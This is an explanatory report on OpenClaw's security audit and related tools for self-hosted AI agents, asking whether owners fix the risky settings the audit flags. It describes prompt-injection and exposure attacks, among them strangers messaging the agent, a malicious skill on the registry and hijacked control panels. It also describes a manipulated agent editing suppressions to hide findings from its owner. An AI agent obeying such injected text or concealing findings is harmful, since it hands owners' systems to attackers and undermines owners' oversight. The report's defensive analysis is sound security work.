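# Do users act on configuration self-audits of self-hosted AI agents?

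## Self-hosted agents, their risky settings and the tools that check them

A self-hosted AI agent is a program that a person installs and runs on a machine they control. It uses a language model to carry out tasks with that person's files, commands and accounts. The owner chooses the agent's settings, whereas a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers chooses the settings for its users. Some settings let strangers take over a self-hosted agent and whatever it can reach. Developers of these agents therefore ship configuration self-audits, which read the user's settings and report the risky ones. The report protects users only if they then change those settings, and it is unclear how often they do.

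The running example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and was renamed OpenClaw on 29 January. Within weeks it had over 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026).

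### From a message to a command

Suppose the owner sends the agent a Telegram message asking it to collect last month's invoices in one folder. In the architecture Suwansathit and colleagues describe, a Telegram adapter receives the message, checks the sender against a list of permitted senders, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and passes it to the gateway. The gateway is an always-running process through which all the other components connect. The agent runtime then assembles a prompt from standing instructions, earlier conversation and the new message, and sends it to the model, which may run on an outside provider's servers or the owner's hardware.

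The model returns text for the owner, a tool call, or both. OpenClaw defines a tool as a typed function that the agent can call, for instance to run a shell command, control a browser or send a message. The runtime handles some calls itself, such as reading a file. It forwards others through the gateway to a privileged process on the host, the machine where the commands run. The owner receives the reply through Telegram.

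Text that reaches the model can end up as a command on someone's computer, and some of that text comes from web pages, documents and other people's messages rather than from the owner. Any of these may contain instructions meant for the agent (prompt injection). OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." It advises owners to assume that outsiders can manipulate the model and to limit the damage in advance.

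### The settings that matter

Network binding determines which machines can connect to the gateway. Under loopback binding, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, and OpenClaw's *Network exposure* gives this as the default on an ordinary host. An owner who wants to reach the agent from another computer may bind it more widely, which can open the gateway to the whole internet if it runs on a rented server with a public address. An installation that answers connections from the internet is an exposed instance, even if it then asks for a password. In containers, the packaged environments in which many people run server software, the gateway listens on all network interfaces by default so that port forwarding works. Whether outsiders can reach it then depends on how the owner set up the surrounding network.

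Gateway authentication means that the gateway accepts a client only if it provides a secret, usually a long random token or a password. Without it, anyone who can open a connection can operate the agent. OpenClaw requires authentication by default and generates a token during setup, even for a loopback installation. A reverse proxy is a server that takes outside connections and passes them to a program behind it. If the proxy and the gateway run on the same machine, visitors from the internet can look like local users. The current gateway rejects such traffic on its protected routes until the owner names the proxy in the configuration.

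Many owners never change the network settings and talk to the agent only through chat apps, where a separate policy controls who may message it. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes four options. The default is pairing, in which an unknown sender gets a code that expires after an hour and the agent ignores that person until the owner approves the request. The owner can instead admit only a fixed list of people, switch direct messages off, or open the agent to everyone, which lets strangers give it orders that it carries out with the owner's permissions.

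The remaining settings affect what the agent can do or disclose once someone reaches it. Sandboxing runs the agent's tools in a container or on a separate machine. It is off by default in OpenClaw, and without it a mistaken or malicious command acts on the owner's files and processes. Even with the sandbox on, the gateway stays on the host. The developers concede that the boundary is imperfect, but it limits the harm "when the model does something dumb."

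Command approval puts a person, or a list of permitted commands, between the model and the shell. The modes in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* range from blocking every command on the host to running all of them. The default runs commands without asking, so nobody sees a destructive command before it takes effect. The developers defend this as a deliberate convenience for a single trusted owner. Suwansathit and colleagues found that attackers could also bypass the list of permitted commands, because OpenClaw identified commands by parsing their text, and tricks as small as a line break or an abbreviated option could defeat the parser.

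Plugins add functions written by third parties. They run inside the gateway process (OpenClaw, *Tool and agent permissions*), so a hostile plugin has all the gateway's powers. Skills, which are files of instructions for the model, pose a similar danger. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, describes a demonstration, which it dates to 26 January, in which researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill on OpenClaw's public registry. Flaws in the registry's programming interface helped the skill reach over 4,000 downloads within an hour.

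The last risk is stored credentials. OpenClaw tells owners to assume that anything in its state folder may contain secrets or private data. The folder holds transcripts of private messages, according to OpenClaw, and login details for chat accounts, so anyone who can read it can use those accounts.

OpenClaw's *Security* describes the defaults as conservative. That is fair for the settings that control who can reach the agent, at least outside containers, but hard to accept for sandboxing and command approval, which default to the permissive end of the range. To act on a warning, an owner with an open gateway usually has to undo their own change, whereas an owner without a sandbox has to depart from the default and restrict an agent that works.

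### The exposed control interfaces of January 2026

MITRE investigated several OpenClaw incidents for ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In the earliest, dated 25 January 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces, the web pages where owners manage and chat with their agents, on the public internet. The researcher used them to access the agent's configuration file, which held credentials for a variety of connected applications. The researcher then typed prompts into the chat window, made the agent run its skills, and gained root access (unrestricted administrator rights) inside the container where the agent ran.

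The attack needed no elaborate exploit because the interface was reachable, the agent could read the file that held the credentials, and it followed instructions typed into the chat window. *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* (Constantinescu, 2026), a report for the security company Bitdefender, described live administrative panels open to anyone who knew where to look and attributed the exposure to misconfiguration. "Hundreds" refers to the interfaces that the researcher found, not to agents that criminals took over. A program could have read most of the settings involved and reported them to the owner.

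A configuration check has limits, because an owner can have every setting right and still run a vulnerable version. MITRE records a second case, in which a researcher showed on 1 February that one click on a crafted link could compromise the host. The malicious page used the victim's own browser to reach the local gateway, so loopback binding was no defence. The attacker could then rewrite the agent's configuration, switch off the request for user confirmation and run commands outside the sandbox. The cause was a flaw in the code, and the remedy is an update. Such flaws were common. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, 121 of them concerning the gateway's connection interface.

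### Four ways to deal with a risky setting

OpenClaw's developers pitch `openclaw security audit` as the "one command" that shows an owner whether an installation has drifted from its defaults. It reads the configuration and the permissions on important files, then lists its findings. Each finding is one risky setting, usually with a severity and a suggested fix. The plain command changes nothing, according to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, but an extra option applies a narrow set of repairs. Because the audit runs on request, it helps only owners who think to run it.

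People typically run a health check because something has stopped working. OpenClaw's *Doctor* describes `openclaw doctor` as a repair and migration tool, and security warnings are one item in a list of checks that also includes outdated configuration keys and shell completion. The update command runs a doctor pass automatically, so the tool can reach owners who never think about security.

A setup wizard runs before a risky configuration exists. According to OpenClaw, its first-run wizard covers the model provider, the agent's working folder, the gateway's port, binding and authentication and, optionally, chat channels and a background service. The wizard can warn the user or write a safe value itself, as it does with the token. A wizard can also carry over old choices. The setup command of Hermes, another agent framework, looks for an existing OpenClaw folder and offers to import it, including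 secrets, according to Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw*.

Some OpenClaw safety checks stop the program instead of only warning the owner, which engineers call failing closed. Owners can overlook a warning for months, but they will notice if the agent won't run. OpenClaw's gateway will not start on a non-loopback address unless the owner has configured authentication, and it rejects blank passwords and the placeholder values printed in its documentation. It also won't start with Funnel, a feature of the networking service Tailscale that publishes a local program to the internet, unless the owner has set a password.

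### Six steps from warning to lasting repair

Take an owner whose gateway listens on every network interface. For an audit to improve matters, six things have to happen.

1. Run: the owner, or an automatic process, starts the check.
2. Detect: the check has a rule for this fault and can see it. A check that reads only the agent's own configuration may miss a port that the owner opened elsewhere, say in a cloud provider's control panel.
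3. Notice: the owner sees the finding among the rest of the output.
4. Understand: the owner grasps that the setting lets other machines connect, and why that is dangerous.
5. Repair: the owner changes the setting correctly, perhaps at the price of losing access from a phone.
6. Stay repaired: the safe value survives later edits, reinstallation and, as the February case shows, attackers who rewrite the configuration.

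The steps multiply. If each *p* is the share of cases that pass a step among those that passed the step before, then

P(lasting repair) = *p*(run) × *p*(detect) × *p*(notice) × *p*(understand) × *p*(repair) × *p*(stay repaired).

Using an invented figure of 80 per cent for every step, the product is about 26 per cent. If only one owner in ten runs the audit, better wording cannot raise the result above 10 per cent. The alternatives to an audit improve particular steps. A health check inside the update command completes the first step for everyone who updates. If the agent will not start until the setting is fixed, the owner is very unlikely to miss the problem, but must still understand the error message and may fix it badly, for example by setting a guessable password.

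### What counts as heeding a warning

Heeding a warning means changing the risky setting, or abandoning the risky action, because of the warning. Reading a finding or agreeing with it does not count. OpenClaw lets owners suppress a finding they have decided to accept, which removes it from the active list but leaves the setting unchanged, so suppression does not count either. Suppressing a finding need not be a mistake, since the developers regard an agent that answers everyone in a private family chat as a normal deployment. A low rate of heeding may therefore mean that users are careless, or that many findings do not apply to them.

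It is hard to show that a warning caused a repair, because some owners would have closed the gateway anyway, after reading the news or moving to a new machine. The cleanest measure compares similar groups of owners, subtracting the share of installations with the safe setting among those who did not receive the warning from the share among those who did. Comparing counts from before and after a warning would attribute every repair made in between to the warning.

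What people do also deserves more weight than what they say they would do. It is easy to tell a researcher "I would fix that", and most respondents can guess the approved answer, but the repair itself takes time and may break something the owner uses every day. Owners can also be mistaken, believing they closed a gateway that is still reachable from outside. A configuration file or a network scan shows whether it is closed but reveals little about motive, so interviews and surveys are still useful. Researchers have measured behaviour directly far more often for browser warnings, developer tools and server administration than for self-hosted agents.

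## What an agent audit detects, repairs and leaves unchanged

OpenClaw publishes a catalogue of the faults its audit detects, marking which kinds the audit can repair automatically. These repairs cover file permissions and group chats. The owner still has to make almost every decision about who can reach the agent over a network.

### What the command reads

When run without options, `openclaw security audit` checks the configuration and file permissions but does not load installed plugins, according to OpenClaw. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* tells owners to run it after any configuration change and before opening the agent to a network.

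Many of the rules test a combination of settings. An open group chat is a nuisance if the agent can only talk but dangerous if it can run commands, so one rule flags open groups whose members can use command or file tools without a sandbox. Other rules check for protections that do nothing. An owner may have filled in the sandbox settings but left the sandbox off, or disabled the tools for writing files but not the shell, which can also write files. Some owners list forbidden commands as patterns, although OpenClaw matches only exact names. These findings are probably the most useful to a careful owner, who has no other reason to suspect a problem.

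The audit rates each finding as info, warn or critical, and for some rules the rating depends on the rest of the configuration. For example, if one person runs several agents on one gateway for different purposes, and the agents can read each other's conversations, the audit rates this as info. It raises the rating to warn if one of the agents has a sandbox or tighter tool restrictions, because the owner then seems to trust the agents to different degrees.

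A warning does not always mean that the owner made a mistake. The audit warns owners who have explicitly allowed every command on the host, even though that permission is the default. OpenClaw calls this "a broad posture warning, not proof of a bug." The audit also flags models of up to 300 billion parameters that have web or browser tools and no sandbox, on the grounds that smaller models are easier to manipulate. Most models that fit on home hardware are below that size, so people who host the model as well as the agent will often see this finding.

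The `--deep` option adds a live check of the running gateway, any checks that plugins supply, and a scan of plugin and skill code for suspicious patterns. According to OpenClaw's *Security audit checks*, the scan reads at most 500 source files per plugin or skill, starting with the plugin's declared entry points, and skips files larger than one mebibyte. If the scan stops early, the audit warns that some files went unread. This warning does not mean that those files contain anything harmful.

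With `--json`, the command prints its results in a format other programs can read. Every finding has a fixed identifier, such as `gateway.token_too_short`, and a script can pick out the critical ones. An owner could schedule the audit every night and receive a message only when a critical finding appears. This would automate the first of the six steps from warning to repair, but the owner has to set it up.

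### How owners accept a finding

A suppression specifies the exact identifier of the finding that the owner accepts. It can also require certain words in the finding's title or details, so that it covers, for example, one plugin rather than every plugin with the same problem. The owner can include a reason. The JSON output keeps suppressed findings in a separate list.

OpenClaw limits how much a suppression can hide. While any suppression is active, the report includes an info-level notice that it is filtered, and the owner cannot suppress that notice. The audit also reports each dangerous override as a separate finding, so suppressing one does not hide others enabled later, even though they all share an identifier.

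The agent itself may be able to edit the suppression list. When an agent's shell command changes the suppressions, OpenClaw applies only its ordinary command-approval policy, which by default lets commands run without asking. Someone who manipulates the agent through a malicious document could therefore hide findings from its owner. The notice would remain, but at the lowest severity, so a script that checks only for critical findings would miss it.

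### What `--fix` changes

The catalogue lists about 120 kinds of finding and marks 15 as automatically repairable. All 15 concern permissions on files and folders that hold the configuration, credentials, conversations or logs. On Unix, the repair restricts files to mode 600 and folders to mode 700, which give only the owner's account access. On Windows, it resets the equivalent access lists.

The catalogue always rates 29 findings as critical and marks seven of them as repairable, all of which again involve file permissions. The other 22 include a gateway that accepts remote connections without a shared secret, exposure to the internet through Tailscale's Funnel, direct messages open to everyone, and a sandbox that shares the host's network.

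`--fix` repairs slightly more than the column shows. It also changes open group policies to allowlists on the supported channels, which can clear several findings that the catalogue marks as not repairable. It does not do this for direct messages, so an agent that answers private messages from any stranger will still do so afterwards, and the critical finding will stay in the report.

OpenClaw also lists what the option leaves alone. It does not:

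- replace tokens, passwords or API keys
- disable tools such as command execution
- change the gateway's binding, authentication or network exposure
- remove or rewrite plugins and skills

The developers call the option "intentionally narrow", probably because the right fix often depends on what the owner intended. Hardly anyone wants a credentials file to be readable by every account on the machine, so a program can fix that without asking. But it cannot determine whether the owner opened the gateway to the home network by accident or to reach the agent from a phone, and closing a gateway that was opened on purpose would cut the owner off from a working agent. Changing a token would also disconnect every device that uses the old one.

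Because of this caution, `--fix` can resolve many findings but few of the most urgent ones. OpenClaw's recommended order for dealing with findings starts with open chats combined with powerful tools, followed by public network exposure, which owners should "fix immediately". Remote browser control is next, then file permissions, then plugins. Of these, `--fix` handles only file permissions and the group-chat part of the first item.

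The set of repairs also changes between releases. According to an earlier version of OpenClaw's guide, `--fix` restored a logging setting that masks sensitive data in tool output, but the current list of repairs omits it. An owner who follows an old tutorial may expect a repair that `--fix` no longer makes.

### A worked example

Take an invented owner, Dana, who runs OpenClaw on a small computer at home. Dana wants to reach it from a laptop and lets a family WhatsApp group talk to it. The configuration file contains these settings:

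```json5
{
  gateway: {
    bind: "lan",
    auth: { mode: "token", token: "claw-home-2026" },
  },
  channels: {
    whatsapp: { groupPolicy: "open" },
  },
}
```

The file has mode 644, so every account on the computer can read it. Every other setting has its default value, so the sandbox is off and the agent can run commands. The table applies OpenClaw's published rules to this case. A live run might produce more findings, depending on Dana's plugins and tools.

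| Fault | Finding and severity | After `--fix` |
|---|---|---|
| Every account can read the file | `fs.config.perms_world_readable`, critical | Repaired: mode 600 |
| Anyone in a group can reach command and file tools | `security.exposure.open_groups_with_runtime_or_fs`, critical or warn | Cleared: the group policy is now an allowlist |
| The token has 14 characters | `gateway.token_too_short`, warn | Unchanged |
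| No list of permitted web origins for the control interface | `gateway.control_ui.allowed_origins_required`, critical | Unchanged |
| No limit on repeated login attempts | `gateway.auth_no_rate_limit`, warn | Unchanged |
| The gateway listens beyond its own machine | No finding of its own | Unchanged |

The last row may be surprising, because the catalogue does have a critical finding for a remote binding, `gateway.bind_no_auth`. But that finding applies only when there is no shared secret, and Dana has a weak one. The binding shows up indirectly, through the two findings about web origins and login attempts. Dana could read the whole report without learning that both result from one decision, to listen on the network. If Dana deleted the token, `gateway.bind_no_auth` would appear, but the current gateway would also refuse to start.

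OpenClaw warns about the short token because the token falls below its 24-character threshold. According to the documentation, the test counts characters and does not measure how hard the token is to guess.

When Dana runs `openclaw security audit --fix`, the command makes its repairs before it audits, so the report lists only the problems that remain. The command makes the configuration file private and changes the group policy to an allowlist. Because the group is on WhatsApp, OpenClaw fills the list from its stored record of approved senders, if there is one. Relatives whom Dana never approved can no longer use the agent in the group, and Dana may hear about this from them before noticing it in the output.

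One critical finding and two warnings remain, and the way to resolve them depends on whether Dana wants to keep the network binding. Dana could return the gateway to loopback and reach it through an SSH tunnel or through Tailscale Serve, which makes a local program available to the owner's other devices over a private network. OpenClaw recommends Serve rather than a network binding. Returning to loopback should clear the findings about web origins and login attempts, since both concern a gateway that other machines can reach, though Serve produces an info-level finding of its own. To keep the network binding, Dana would need to name the permitted origins, set a rate limit and restrict the port with a firewall.

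The token needs replacing either way. OpenClaw suggests a command that generates 64 random characters, after which Dana has to update the laptop and check that the gateway rejects the old token. Until the repair, any account or program on the computer could also have copied the token from the readable file. Running `--fix` makes the file private, which clears the critical permissions finding, but it never replaces the token. A copy made before the repair, the most serious possible consequence of the open permissions, would therefore still work.

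### The health check repairs other things

OpenClaw's `doctor` command overlaps with the audit but checks security less thoroughly. It prints a security note only when it finds a problem, such as a channel open to direct messages without an allowlist, and OpenClaw's *Gateway, service, and security checks* refers owners to the audit for the full inventory. OpenClaw's *What doctor checks* also lists a check of the configuration file's permissions, so `doctor` should find Dana's readable file. The documented token check looks for a missing token and offers to generate one, so it may not flag Dana's short token.

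The health check can repair one problem that the audit only reports. Webhooks, the addresses other services use to trigger the agent, have their own token, but some owners reuse the gateway's token there. Anyone who holds the webhook token can then also operate the gateway. The audit rates this as critical. The health check, run as `openclaw doctor --fix`, replaces the reused webhook token if it is stored in the configuration. The owner still has to give the new token to the services that send the webhooks.

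An owner could easily confuse the two `--fix` options. The audit's version makes a small, fixed set of changes. The health check's version also migrates old data, and if the gateway runs as a managed service, it stops that service and restarts it afterwards, even when nothing needs repair. OpenClaw's *Run doctor* warns that plain `doctor`, without `--fix`, can still copy old configuration and migrate stored data, and that the option for running without prompts "suppresses prompts, not writes." Owners who want only a report have to use `--lint` or `--json`. The `--lint` option exits with an error code when it finds a problem above a chosen severity, so an automated process can stop on it.

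The health check that runs with each update may be incomplete. On large installations, OpenClaw can save time by postponing some optional checks, including plugin inspection, which it records as deferred rather than passed or failed. The health check also covers only part of what the audit checks, so an owner who updates regularly and sees no security note may still have issues that only the audit would report.

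### Add-on auditors and the checks in Hermes

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for OpenClaw that combines written safety rules for the agent, a plugin and a second, supervising agent. The plugin looks for exposed gateway ports, weak file permissions, missing authentication and credentials stored in plain text. Its hardening module can bind the gateway to the local machine, a change that OpenClaw's `--fix` does not make. This would have blocked network access to Dana's gateway, including from the laptop.

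ClawKeeper also addresses the last of the six steps, keeping the repair in place. The plugin stores cryptographic fingerprints of the main configuration file and two files containing the agent's standing instructions, and flags unauthorised changes to any of them. A scheduled scan can inspect the agent's state without the owner asking.

Liu and colleagues tested the whole ClawKeeper system on 20 cases of misconfiguration and known vulnerabilities, such as a gateway that listened on every interface without authentication. Two people read the record of each run and judged whether the system had detected and blocked the threat without damaging legitimate functions. ClawKeeper succeeded in 17 of the 20 cases (85 per cent), against 50 to 65 per cent for three other add-ons. Each case is worth five percentage points, and the researchers chose the cases themselves. They did not compare ClawKeeper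 with OpenClaw's own audit, so the result does not show whether an owner who already uses that audit would gain anything. The trial also involved no owners, so it did not measure how people respond to what the software catches.

They concede that the plugin depends on fixed rules and can miss new kinds of attack. A safety component inside the agent is also exposed to the agent's weaknesses, since an attacker who can give the agent instructions can tell it to uninstall the component, so they add the supervising agent as a separate process. When the supervising agent runs in the cloud, it receives live session data from the owner's machine, which some owners will regard as a new risk.

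An unrelated tool is also called ClawKeeper. The ecosyste.ms software index entry *rad-security/clawkeeper* (2026) describes it as a scanner for macOS and Linux machines that host agents, with automatic repairs and 42 checks for misconfiguration, exposed credentials and network settings. It also examines the host computer, which OpenClaw's audit mostly leaves out. Anyone advised to "install ClawKeeper" may need to check which tool the adviser meant.

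Hermes, the agent framework from Nous Research, has a command with almost the same name as OpenClaw's, but it runs a supply-chain audit. According to Nous Research's *CLI Commands Reference*, `hermes security audit` checks the installed Python packages, the packages that plugins require, and certain external tool servers against OSV.dev, a public database of known vulnerabilities in open-source software. The reference does not list bindings, tokens or chat policies among the things it checks. Configuration problems are handled by `hermes doctor`. If an owner moves from OpenClaw to Hermes and gets a clean result from the familiar command, that result doesn't show whether strangers can reach the agent. OpenClaw's catalogue has rules for plugins that are not pinned to a specific version, but none that looks up their known vulnerabilities.

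Hermes also shows some of its warnings during normal use. When someone has switched off the approval prompts for dangerous commands, it shows a red banner at the start of the session and a reminder in the status bar while they are off. An OpenClaw owner learns of a comparable setting by running the audit. The banner and reminder cover only one setting, though, and a screen could not fit a permanent reminder for each of 120 possible findings.

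### Exposure that a local check can miss

Settings in other programs also affect whether a stranger can connect, so the audit can warn about a gateway that nobody outside can reach or report no problems with one that is open.

In a container, the gateway listens on all interfaces by default. The owner starts the container with a command to Docker, the usual software for running containers, and the command's `-p` option connects a port on the host to the gateway's port. If the option begins `-p 127.0.0.1:18789`, only the host can use that port. If the owner shortens it to `-p 18789:18789`, Docker normally accepts connections from any machine that can reach the host. The gateway's configuration file is the same in both cases, so an audit that reads the file returns the same findings.

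A firewall on the host may not protect the gateway. According to OpenClaw, Docker sends traffic for published ports through its own forwarding rules, so the usual rules for traffic addressed to the host do not cover it. An owner can block the port in UFW, a common Linux firewall tool, and see it listed as blocked while the gateway is still open. OpenClaw recommends putting the restriction in a set of rules that are applied before Docker's own. Even there, a rule that names the wrong network interface can fail to apply without warning, and IPv6 addresses need separate rules.

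Cloud firewall rules are even harder for an audit to check because they are not stored on the machine. A gateway with a network-wide binding may be safe behind a rule that blocks all incoming connections. If someone later relaxes that rule, perhaps for a different program, the gateway becomes reachable without any change to OpenClaw's files.

The audit can do a little more with a reverse proxy. It issues a critical finding when a loopback gateway has no authentication, because a proxy on the same machine could expose the gateway to outsiders. But it cannot tell from OpenClaw's configuration whether the proxy authenticates visitors. The proxy must also report each visitor's address accurately. Proxies pass the address on in the X-Forwarded-For header, which visitors can also send themselves. Overwriting the header is safe, but appending the real address to it also passes on any address the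 visitor forged. In the web server nginx, one variable in nginx's own configuration determines which happens.

OpenClaw's running gateway can differ from its configuration file, because a change to the authentication type takes effect only after a restart. If an owner turns on authentication in the file but forgets to restart, the plain audit reads the corrected file while the gateway still runs without authentication. The live check in `--deep` might reveal the difference, since it contacts the gateway itself, but it runs from the owner's side of the firewall and so cannot show what a stranger could reach.

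To find that out, someone has to try connecting from outside. OpenClaw suggests scanning the machine's public address with nmap, a program that tests which ports accept connections, and comparing the open ports with those the owner meant to open. The scan should come from a different network, because a connection from the same network may never pass through the firewall. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook*, a checklist for owners who open the gateway to other machines, also recommends repeating the deep audit after every change, confirming that an authorised connection succeeds and an unauthorised one fails, and writing down which warnings the owner has decided to accept.

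## Whether users run the check and see its result

When a user binds the gateway to the home network so that a laptop can connect, the laptop connects and nothing on the screen suggests that a security check is due. The user has to know that the audit command exists and remember to run it when everything seems fine. Users who do are probably more careful than the rest and less likely to have left a gateway open in the first place.

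`openclaw status`, the command for checking on the agent, reports on chat channels and sessions. According to OpenClaw, it skips the security audit to stay fast unless the user adds `--all` or `--deep`, so users who don't know about these options won't see audit results when they run it.

### How many owners run the audit

There appear to be no published figures on whether users run the check and see its result, either from surveys or from telemetry, the usage statistics that software sends to its developers. OpenClaw's current telemetry could not supply them. By default, an installation sends only a daily update check, which includes its version and operating system. OpenClaw's *Usage telemetry and update checks* lists what owners can agree to add, which is the chat channels, model providers and plugins they have set up and the number of recent sessions, but not which commands they run.

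Adding a count of audit runs would only partly solve the problem. According to OpenClaw, the setup dialogue preselects "No thanks" when it asks about these statistics, and the guided Quick Start skips the question, so the count would cover only owners who chose to take part. The reports also carry no identifier, so if one showed an open gateway on Monday and another showed a closed one on Tuesday, nobody could tell whether they came from the same machine. OpenClaw's developers accept this loss to protect privacy, but it means they could not use the telemetry to tell whether an owner fixed a problem that the audit found.

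OpenClaw's *ClawVitals*, a security review on its plugin hub, describes an audit plugin that sends aggregate scan results to its maker by default. Even if the maker published them, these results would cover only people who chose to install a security scanner. Issue trackers have a similar bias, since anyone who complains about an audit's output has already run the audit. The best evidence on whether users run checks and notice the results therefore comes from other software.

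### Warnings that interrupt

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, tested web browsers' warnings about phishing sites, which imitate trusted sites to collect passwords. They recruited 60 people around Pittsburgh and told them the study was about online shopping. Each participant bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from an eBay shop, using their own accounts and credit cards. After each purchase, the experimenter sent an email that appeared to come from the shop, warning that the order would be cancelled unless the participant followed a link. The link led to a fake login page that the researchers had set the browsers to recognise as fraudulent.

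The researchers grouped people by the browser they already used. Firefox dimmed the page and put a dialogue box over it. One version of the Internet Explorer warning replaced the page with a full-screen message that recommended leaving. Users had to make a choice before continuing past either of these warnings. A second Internet Explorer warning was a small box that users could only dismiss and that did not block the login form. The last group used older browsers and saw no warning.

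| Warning | Opened a fake page | Entered no details |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interrupting | 20 | 20 |
| Internet Explorer, interrupting | 19 | 10 |
| Internet Explorer, not interrupting | 10 | 1 |
| None | 9 | 0 |

Of the 39 people who were shown an interrupting warning, 30 (77 per cent) heeded it, though the paper's abstract gives 79 per cent. The small warning box was no more effective than no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the user had started typing by then, the next keystroke dismissed it. Six of the ten people in that group missed it this way at least once, including two who missed it on both sites.

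Interrupting users protected even those who did not read the warning text. Only 13 of the 20 Firefox users read a whole warning, yet all 20 left the site. Two Internet Explorer users closed the window at once, went back to the email and tried the link again. They did this four or five times before concluding that the websites were broken. They gave away no passwords, although they never learned what the danger was.

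The groups were small, and people had chosen their own browsers. Besides differing in timing, the small box gave no recommendation and offered no alternative, unlike the other warnings. Some who noticed it understood that it concerned security but did not know what to do. Interrupting people is also not enough by itself, since nearly half of those who saw Internet Explorer's full-screen warning still entered their details. Many of them took it for a routine message they had learned to ignore. Still, interrupting warnings also work outside the laboratory. *Alice in Warningland*, a field study of over 25 million browser warnings, found that users continued through only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's.

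Agent owners differ from these shoppers in two ways that probably lower the rate. Leaving a website takes a second, whereas closing a gateway means editing a configuration and perhaps losing access from a phone. Owners are also likely to be more technical than the average shopper, and Egelman and colleagues noticed that Internet Explorer users with more technical experience tended to ignore the warnings more. They saw no such trend among Firefox users, who all complied.

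### An overnight list and a comment in code review

Facebook's experience with Infer is closer to a configuration audit, because the faults are in something the recipient is responsible for. Infer is a static analyser, which looks for faults in source code without running it. At first Facebook ran it every night on all the code of its Android app. The Infer team went through the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers acted on almost none, although the team believed that fewer than one in five were false alarms.

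The team then ran Infer on each proposed change during code review, when colleagues read new code before it is added to the shared code. Infer posted its findings as comments next to those of the human reviewers, usually within about 15 minutes. Developers now fixed over 70 per cent of the problems it reported, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed.

The findings arrived earlier, but several other things had changed too. Facebook's developers stressed that a code review comment concerned work they already had in mind, whereas an item from the nightly list made them stop working on one problem and recall the details of another. The comment also went to the person whose change had caused the fault. With the nightly list, that person might already have moved to another team or left the company.

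The faults also differed. In code review, Infer by default reported only faults that the change introduced, while the nightly list included old ones. A developer may reasonably doubt that an old fault matters when millions of people already use the app. Repair was probably easier during review, when the author was still revising the code, and a colleague could see if the author ignored the comment. Reports also compete for developers' attention. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), reports about code already merged into the shared version usually arrive as tasks, and a single engineer can have hundreds of tasks waiting.

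Facebook changed all of this at once and did not assign developers to one method or the other at random, so the jump from near zero to 70 per cent does not measure the effect of timing alone. It does rule out the explanation that the first attempt failed because the findings were too poor to act on. Lists can still be useful when reading them is part of someone's job. Facebook's security engineers browse the results of another analyser, Zoncolan, and pass important problems to the developers concerned. The owner of a self-hosted agent rarely has a security engineer, and has no reviewer waiting to approve a change to a configuration file.

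### Why developers leave checkers unused

Developers can think a checker is worthwhile and still not run it. *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with 20 developers, 16 professionals at a large company and four graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought static analysis tools were worthwhile, but 19 complained about how hard the results were to understand, 17 about configuring the tools, 15 about how the tools fitted into their work, and 14 about the output, including its false alarms and long, undifferentiated lists.

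Complaints about how a checker fits into developers' workflow bear most directly on whether anyone runs it. Several developers disliked having to open a separate view in their editor to see the full list of bugs. One thought this guaranteed that unmotivated colleagues would never look. Another said, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it." Three said one reason they used a checker was that it was already part of their editor. By this standard, OpenClaw owners who manage the agent from a phone are the worst placed to run the plain audit, because it requires a terminal on the machine that runs the gateway.

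The developers disagreed about when checks should run. Some wanted them to run in the background while they typed, and others wanted results when they built the program, at a natural stopping point. One was bothered even by a checker that waited for idle moments. Many wanted to put a finding aside and return to it later. One wanted to record why a warning was harmless for now and what would make it matter. The reason field in an OpenClaw suppression allows this.

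Johnson and colleagues interviewed only people who had used static analysis tools, and they acknowledge that others may not know the tools exist. That could be the most common reason agent owners don't run a self-audit. Nguyen Quang Do, Wright and Ali (2020) observed in *Why Do Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools?* that earlier work had concentrated on usability problems, so these interviews may not be a reliable guide to how many people would run a better tool.

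### Where an agent audit could reach its owner

None of these studies observed people who run self-hosted agents, so the comparison below is inferred from browsers and developer tools. It covers four ways to deliver the same findings: on request, at startup, when a setting changes, and in the chat where the owner already talks to the agent.

An audit on request has one real advantage, which is that the person who typed the command is looking at the screen. Automatic delivery reaches more owners but gets less attention from each. If *p*(run) is the share of owners who run the audit themselves, automatic delivery puts the finding before more eyes whenever

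*p*(notice, automatic) > *p*(run) × *p*(notice, on request).

If 10 per cent of owners run the audit and 90 per cent of those notice the finding (both figures are invented), 9 per cent of all owners notice it. An automatic message informs more owners if more than 9 per cent notice it. That is a low threshold, although people who asked for the result are probably more ready to act on it. Running the audit on request is still useful just before an owner opens the agent to a network, when a full report is worth reading.

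Every owner starts the gateway, and OpenClaw already checks for at least one fault at that point. According to OpenClaw, if the webhook token matches the gateway's token or password, startup logs a security warning and continues. But the gateway often runs as a background service that starts with the computer, so the warning goes into a log that nobody is watching. That makes it a weaker warning than the small box in Internet Explorer, which at least appeared in front of the user. A gateway can also run for weeks without a restart.

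The finding could instead appear where the owner will look next, such as the control interface. OpenClaw already displays a notice when a new version is available, and the developers can attach a short note to it. Because the update check sends nothing about the configuration, that note can only give general advice. A specific warning such as "your gateway accepts connections without a password" would have to come from a check on the owner's own machine. To fully interrupt the owner, the gateway would have to stop and wait for an answer, and because it is a background service, this would leave the agent offline.

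Showing findings when a setting changes is the nearest equivalent to Infer's comments in code review. The owner has just made the change, still has the setting in mind, and can undo it in seconds. The software could compare the findings before and after the edit and show only the new ones. In Dana's case, it could report, as soon as the binding changed, that other machines on the network can now connect. The audit has no finding for the binding itself, so the developers would need to write that message.

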